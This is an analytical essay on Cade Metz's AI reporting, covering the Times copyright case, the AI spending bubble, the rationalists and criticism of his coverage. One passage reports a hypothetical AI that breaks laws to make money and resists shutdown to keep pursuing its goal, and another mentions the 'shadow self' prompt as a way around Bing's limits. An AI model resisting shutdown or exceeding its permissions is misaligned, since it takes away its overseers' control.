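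In Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*, Kopit Levien said of the AI companies, "They stole our stuff," and added that they used it to build products that compete with the Times. Asked whether training or the chatbots' output worried her more, she didn't choose, but said she wanted payment and control for any use of the paper's work. The Times has also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, but it has a deal with Amazon, so it accepts AI companies using its journalism if they pay and agree to its terms.

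OpenAI and Microsoft rely on fair use, an American copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the market for it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports an argument on transformation from a trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which told the court that developers copy works to analyse them, not so that anyone can read the copies. The US government also supports the companies, and Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports its view that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The news organisations reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI,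 Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published extracts from 20 filings that supported it and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The 20 did not include one of the most useful filings, from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. This distinction makes sense, because someone who has read the substance of an article in a chatbot's answer has much less reason to visit the newspaper's website.

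At the start of November 2026, the judge had still not ruled. The publishers want damages for each of 10.8 million works, so a defeat could be extremely expensive for the companies. If the companies win, their training on those articles will not have broken copyright law, and "sin" will look like a loaded word for it. They might still have broken other rules, such as a website's terms of use.

### Spending and the fear of a bubble

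By the fifth episode, in November 2025, the race had become very expensive. *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), published two weeks earlier by Brookings, a Washington think tank, collected the companies' plans from press reports. Amazon intended to spend $100 billion on data centres that year, Microsoft $80 billion and Google $75 billion, a total of $255 billion. Meta had promised more than $600 billion over three years. All four companies donate to Brookings.

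The question in The Daily's description was why Silicon Valley believed in AI so fervently that it would take such risks. Metz gave his own answer the following month, telling PBS's Bennett and Cuevas that the companies expect AI to become much more powerful within a few years and need data centres both to improve it and to deliver it to more people. Data centres take years to build, so a company has to bet now on what customers will pay for in two to four years, and nobody in the Valley wants to miss out.

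An industry can overspend even if every company in it acts sensibly. A company that builds too little may lose the whole market, so each has a reason to build for the share it hopes to win. If five companies each prepare to win half the market, most of them will have built too much. Metz said many people doubt that all the companies in the race can succeed.

Debt makes this more dangerous. For years, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built their data centres essentially with cash on hand. If a company like that builds too much, its shareholders get poor returns for a few years. But Metz said many other firms had joined in and were borrowing far more than the industry had in the past. A borrower has to repay on a fixed date whether or not customers have arrived. If it can't, its lenders lose money too, and may then have less to lend to businesses unrelated to AI.

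Some deals also make demand harder to judge. Metz described companies that take an investment from one of the giants and immediately spend it with the same giant. The giant can then report a sale that it has, in effect, funded. Metz said the companies see this as partnership, while others see it as a sign that the market is less healthy than it looks.

When his interviewer asked whether this was a bubble, Metz was unsure whether the companies could earn enough to pay for it all: "Maybe they can. Maybe they can't." Revenue was already coming in, he said, so it was "really a timing issue" of whether enough would arrive before the debts came due. Errors could also hurt the companies' prospects, because they hope AI will take on more important tasks, and Metz warned that this would be harder if it kept making mistakes. Asked what excited him most, he chose drug discovery, where similar technology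 can help design medicines and vaccines.

Brookings lists other things to watch, including construction delays, how quickly people adopt AI, its price and whether the public trusts it. Competition makes AI cheaper, which should attract more customers, but it also makes it harder for any one company to earn back what it spent.

Investors have so far become more confident in OpenAI. Before Altman's dismissal in 2023, a planned share sale was expected to value the company at nearly $90 billion. Its valuation reached $300 billion in 2025 and $852 billion by May 2026, when it was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. There was no collapse in the first six months after the episode. But valuations also rise in a bubble until it bursts. Metz's test depends on what customers pay, and valuations reflect only what investors expect.

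CBS News reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and Musk's AI company were also moving towards stock market listings. The listings would pass some of the risk to pension funds and small savers, many of whom are already more exposed to AI than they may realise. AI companies accounted for 80% of the gains in American shares in 2025, according to a Times figure that Brookings quotes.

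## How the episodes compare with his writing and other interviews

*Genius Makers* explains AI through the people who built it, which Metz still thinks is the way to understand it. In an interview for a Wharton podcast, summarised in the school's *The People Behind the Machines*, he said that anyone who wants to know where AI is going has to know who built it, what they believed and what they were trying to solve. His episodes of The Daily mostly take the same approach. But none of them is about the rationalists, an internet community that was worrying about AI long before ChatGPT, though he treats that community as very important elsewhere.

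### People and rivalries

Metz interviewed more than 400 people over eight years for his book *Genius Makers*. The book includes a list of "Players", and Gilbey (2021), reviewing it for Times Higher Education, compared it to a Tolstoy novel. Kirkus Reviews described it as a story about "a dozen geniuses" and a cutthroat arms race.

The book opens with the secret auction of the company Hinton started with two of his students. The bidders included Google, Microsoft, the London laboratory DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu. Metz told Gradient Dissent that he had to begin there because the main competitors of the next ten years were already bidding. The price was one of the hardest facts to confirm, and he pieced the story together over months or years from people who each knew part of it.

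He also told Gradient Dissent in March 2021 that the book is about idealistic people who run into corporate and government forces much bigger than themselves. One of his examples was OpenAI, which kept changing its mind about whether to make a profit and whether to share its technology. Less than three years later, The Daily asked him to explain that company's crisis.

Some of Metz's stories show the limits of explaining AI through people. Hinton got neural networks to recognise speech in Microsoft's research lab. The result shocked everyone there, but Microsoft was slow to act on it. Google moved much faster, partly because it had Android phones to put speech recognition on. Hinton's persistence helps explain why the technology existed, but not why Google used it sooner than Microsoft.

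### Which themes reached The Daily

The Hinton and OpenAI episodes are about people, and have "godfather" and "coup" in their titles. The other three are about products, data and money, though the descriptions of the last two also cover the companies' rivalry. Titles are weak evidence of how Metz thinks, since the show's producers may well have written them.

The episode on AI spending has more in common with the book than is obvious. Its description raises the question of why Silicon Valley believes in AI so fervently, and Metz had offered an answer on Gradient Dissent in 2021. He said founders have to believe in what they are doing because belief attracts money and talent. That worked for Facebook because people knew how to build a social network, but AGI is a far bigger goal, and nobody could describe the path to it in more than "very broad strokes". On this view, the fervour is partly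 a business method that the industry has applied to a problem it doesn't fit.

Several subjects that come up in the book or his interviews were not the main subject of any known Metz episode:

- **China.** Baidu was in the auction, and Kirkus Reviews notes the book's contrast between China's heavy investment in AI and American immigration rules that drove talent away. When The Daily covered DeepSeek, its guest was Roose.
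- **Regulation.** The vote on San Francisco's driverless taxis comes closest.
- **Machine consciousness.** Metz is dismissive when it comes up. He told Gradient Dissent that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, had clearly made inflated claims to reporters about machines that would walk, talk and recreate themselves, and the reporters had simply repeated them.
- **The rationalists.** No description of his episodes mentions them.

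The show notes give only each episode's subject and framing, so Metz may have discussed any of these on air. The rationalists' absence still matters, because he thinks their community "has driven a lot of what is happening here", as he told a blogger in 2025.

### The fear of catastrophe, on air and in print

Metz has discussed this fear at length on the radio and in print. He was a guest on the American public radio programme Fresh Air in 2023, soon after hundreds of AI leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On 4 August 2025, the Times published his article "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", about the rationalists and Lighthaven, their meeting place in Berkeley. He also recorded an audio commentary for it.

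On the radio, Metz began by reassuring listeners. "ChatGPT cannot destroy the world, period," he said in Fresh Air's *Flawed chatbot or threat to society?*, and he called such fears hypothetical four times. He attributed them to a "community of people" in the field who had held them since the technology was much simpler, but he didn't name the community or anyone in it.

The host, Terry Gross, kept asking what the fear was, so Metz explained it. AI systems learn from so much data that they pick up behaviour their makers didn't intend. People are starting to give them goals and connect them to other software, and might one day connect them to power grids and stock markets. A system told to make money could do so illegally, or start a revolution in a country where it owned oil futures. It might also resist being turned off, because it couldn't reach its goal if it were off. This is close to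 Hinton's argument about sub-goals, and Metz explains it fairly.

The article names the community and is harder on it. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, by the blogger ZMD, quotes the article as saying that the industry is reckoning with the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I.", "whether they are right or wrong". ZMD, who has also criticised the rationalists, thought that "concerns" would have been enough without "near-religious". The audio commentary went further, saying there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain and calling the claim "an argument based on faith". A reader commenting on the interview complained that Metz had chosen to talk to an archaeologist and a nun who teaches theology about Lighthaven. They could say whether the community resembles a religion, but not whether it is right about AI.

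On Fresh Air, Metz mostly doubted that the danger was near, while in the 2025 passages ZMD quotes, he casts doubt on the believers. ZMD chose those passages to object to them, and the rest of the article may be more balanced. Gross's questions probably explain some of the difference. Speaking rather than writing doesn't, since the bluntest wording was in the audio commentary. Metz's view may also have hardened. In 2021 he applied the religious comparison to both sides of the argument about AGI.

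When ZMD challenged him, Metz gave a more careful version. He said there were trend lines and arguments, but nobody knew how to get to such a machine, yet people were predicting it within a year or two. ZMD replied that this would have been great in the article.

They also argued about evidence. ZMD cited a finding by the research group METR that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz made two reasonable points in reply: METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and trend lines sometimes stop. He then said these trends were "logarithmic" rather than exponential. That is wrong about this trend, because anything that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially. He may have been thinking of a different one, such as how performance improves with computing power.

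METR's findings don't prove that AI will match the brain at everything, but "faith" is a poor word for a forecast based on measurements.

The religious comparison has better support as a description of Silicon Valley's culture. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) treats "techno-religion" there as a subject for serious scholarship. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports the philosopher Émile Torres's view that AI "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible, share the same futuristic faith. Metz told ZMD that rationalists describe themselves in the same language and in stronger terms. But a group's argument about AI can be right even if the group behaves like a church.

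ZMD also asked how AI risk could be a religious concern spread by rationalists when Hinton shared it. Metz told ZMD to listen to the Daily episode, saying, "I push back on so much of what he says." He added that his articles had reported many of Hinton's students disagreeing with Hinton. Metz's own account came two years later, but it suggests that the episode was more sceptical than its published description.

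### Criticism of his coverage

The rationalists' quarrel with Metz began in June 2020, when the author of Slate Star Codex, a popular rationalist blog, took it down because Metz planned to publish his real name. The article appeared in February 2021 and included the name. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew Metz from Metz's reporting on quantum computing. In *On standing up sans backbone*, Aaronson (2021) recounts that he called the article a "hit piece" but at first said he would still talk to Metz, then changed his mind. Some commenters on *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* defended the use of the name, and one wrote that a journalist's job is to inform people, not to be nice to them. Many of Metz's harshest critics on AI are therefore people he has written about, who know the subject well but also have a grievance.

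One of those readers wrote that *Genius Makers* had "totally missed the scaling revolution", the discovery that neural networks keep improving as developers make them bigger and give them more data. Metz's 2021 interview with Gradient Dissent gives this some support. He said GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was impressive but that it was "really hard to see" where it would have a practical use. ChatGPT came out twenty months later. But in the same interview, he correctly expected companies to face a fight over the bias and hate speech such models had learned from human writing.

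In his Financial Times review, *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, John Thornhill called the book colourful and well researched, but said it doesn't press researchers enough on their models' limitations and energy use, and leaves their ambition to build AGI "largely unchallenged". Other reviewers disagreed about what Metz thought of that ambition. The Los Angeles Times' *AI’s humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021) said he clearly sided with people who think AGI is distant or may never come, whereas Kirkus Reviews thought the book made a convincing case that "genuine AI" was on the horizon.

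Some critics complain more broadly that journalists who write about famous founders end up promoting their companies. In On the Media's *How Tired Tropes Drive AI Coverage*, the former technology reporter Sam Harnett says that interviewers cast founders "as heroes who overcome adversity". Another guest, Paris Marx, argues that being treated as a "high priest" helped Altman persuade European officials to weaken rules affecting OpenAI. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, says reporters repeated, without checking, that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. OpenAI had compared it with people who had failed the exam before, and a researcher later put it in the 48th percentile.

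The programme doesn't mention Metz. Its example from the Times is Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which said it wanted to be alive. Marx says Roose's account attributed to the chatbot intentions it didn't have. Metz had been more sceptical when Gross asked him about the same conversation on Fresh Air. He said Roose had asked the chatbot to reveal its "shadow self", a known way around its limits, and that the chatbot was mimicking text from the internet.

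Metz also thinks the press should be more sceptical. He told Gradient Dissent that OpenAI's robotic hand, which could solve a Rubik's cube, was both impressive science and a stunt, and that his job was to show both. He said large companies had helped some researchers get more credit than others by promoting their own versions of events. But the subtitle of his book calls its subjects "mavericks".

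Metz's habits matter more than most reporters' because he has written so much. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study of 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four American and British outlets, of which Metz wrote more than 200, or about one in fifteen. It also cites a study finding that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in the two countries.

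Coverage that concentrates on a few people leaves others out. In December 2023, the Times published another reporter's list of twelve important figures in modern AI, which included no women. VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* pointed out that it omitted Li, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist of AI at Google.

The best reply to the complaint about personalities is that a small number of people do make the important decisions. In a discussion with Michigan Public (2025) about how few people control AI's development, the journalist Gary Rivlin said he was scared by accelerationists who think anything standing in AI's way is bad. Metz told Wharton that some of the people who warn most loudly about AI are also among those building it most aggressively, because they think only they can build it safely, and because of ambition and ego. If their beliefs affect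 what they build, the public needs to know what they believe.

This defence works better for the OpenAI episode than for the Hinton one. Four directors could remove Altman and his employees could force his return, so their motives affected the outcome. Hinton's motives mattered less, since by his own estimate he brought AI forward by a week or two.
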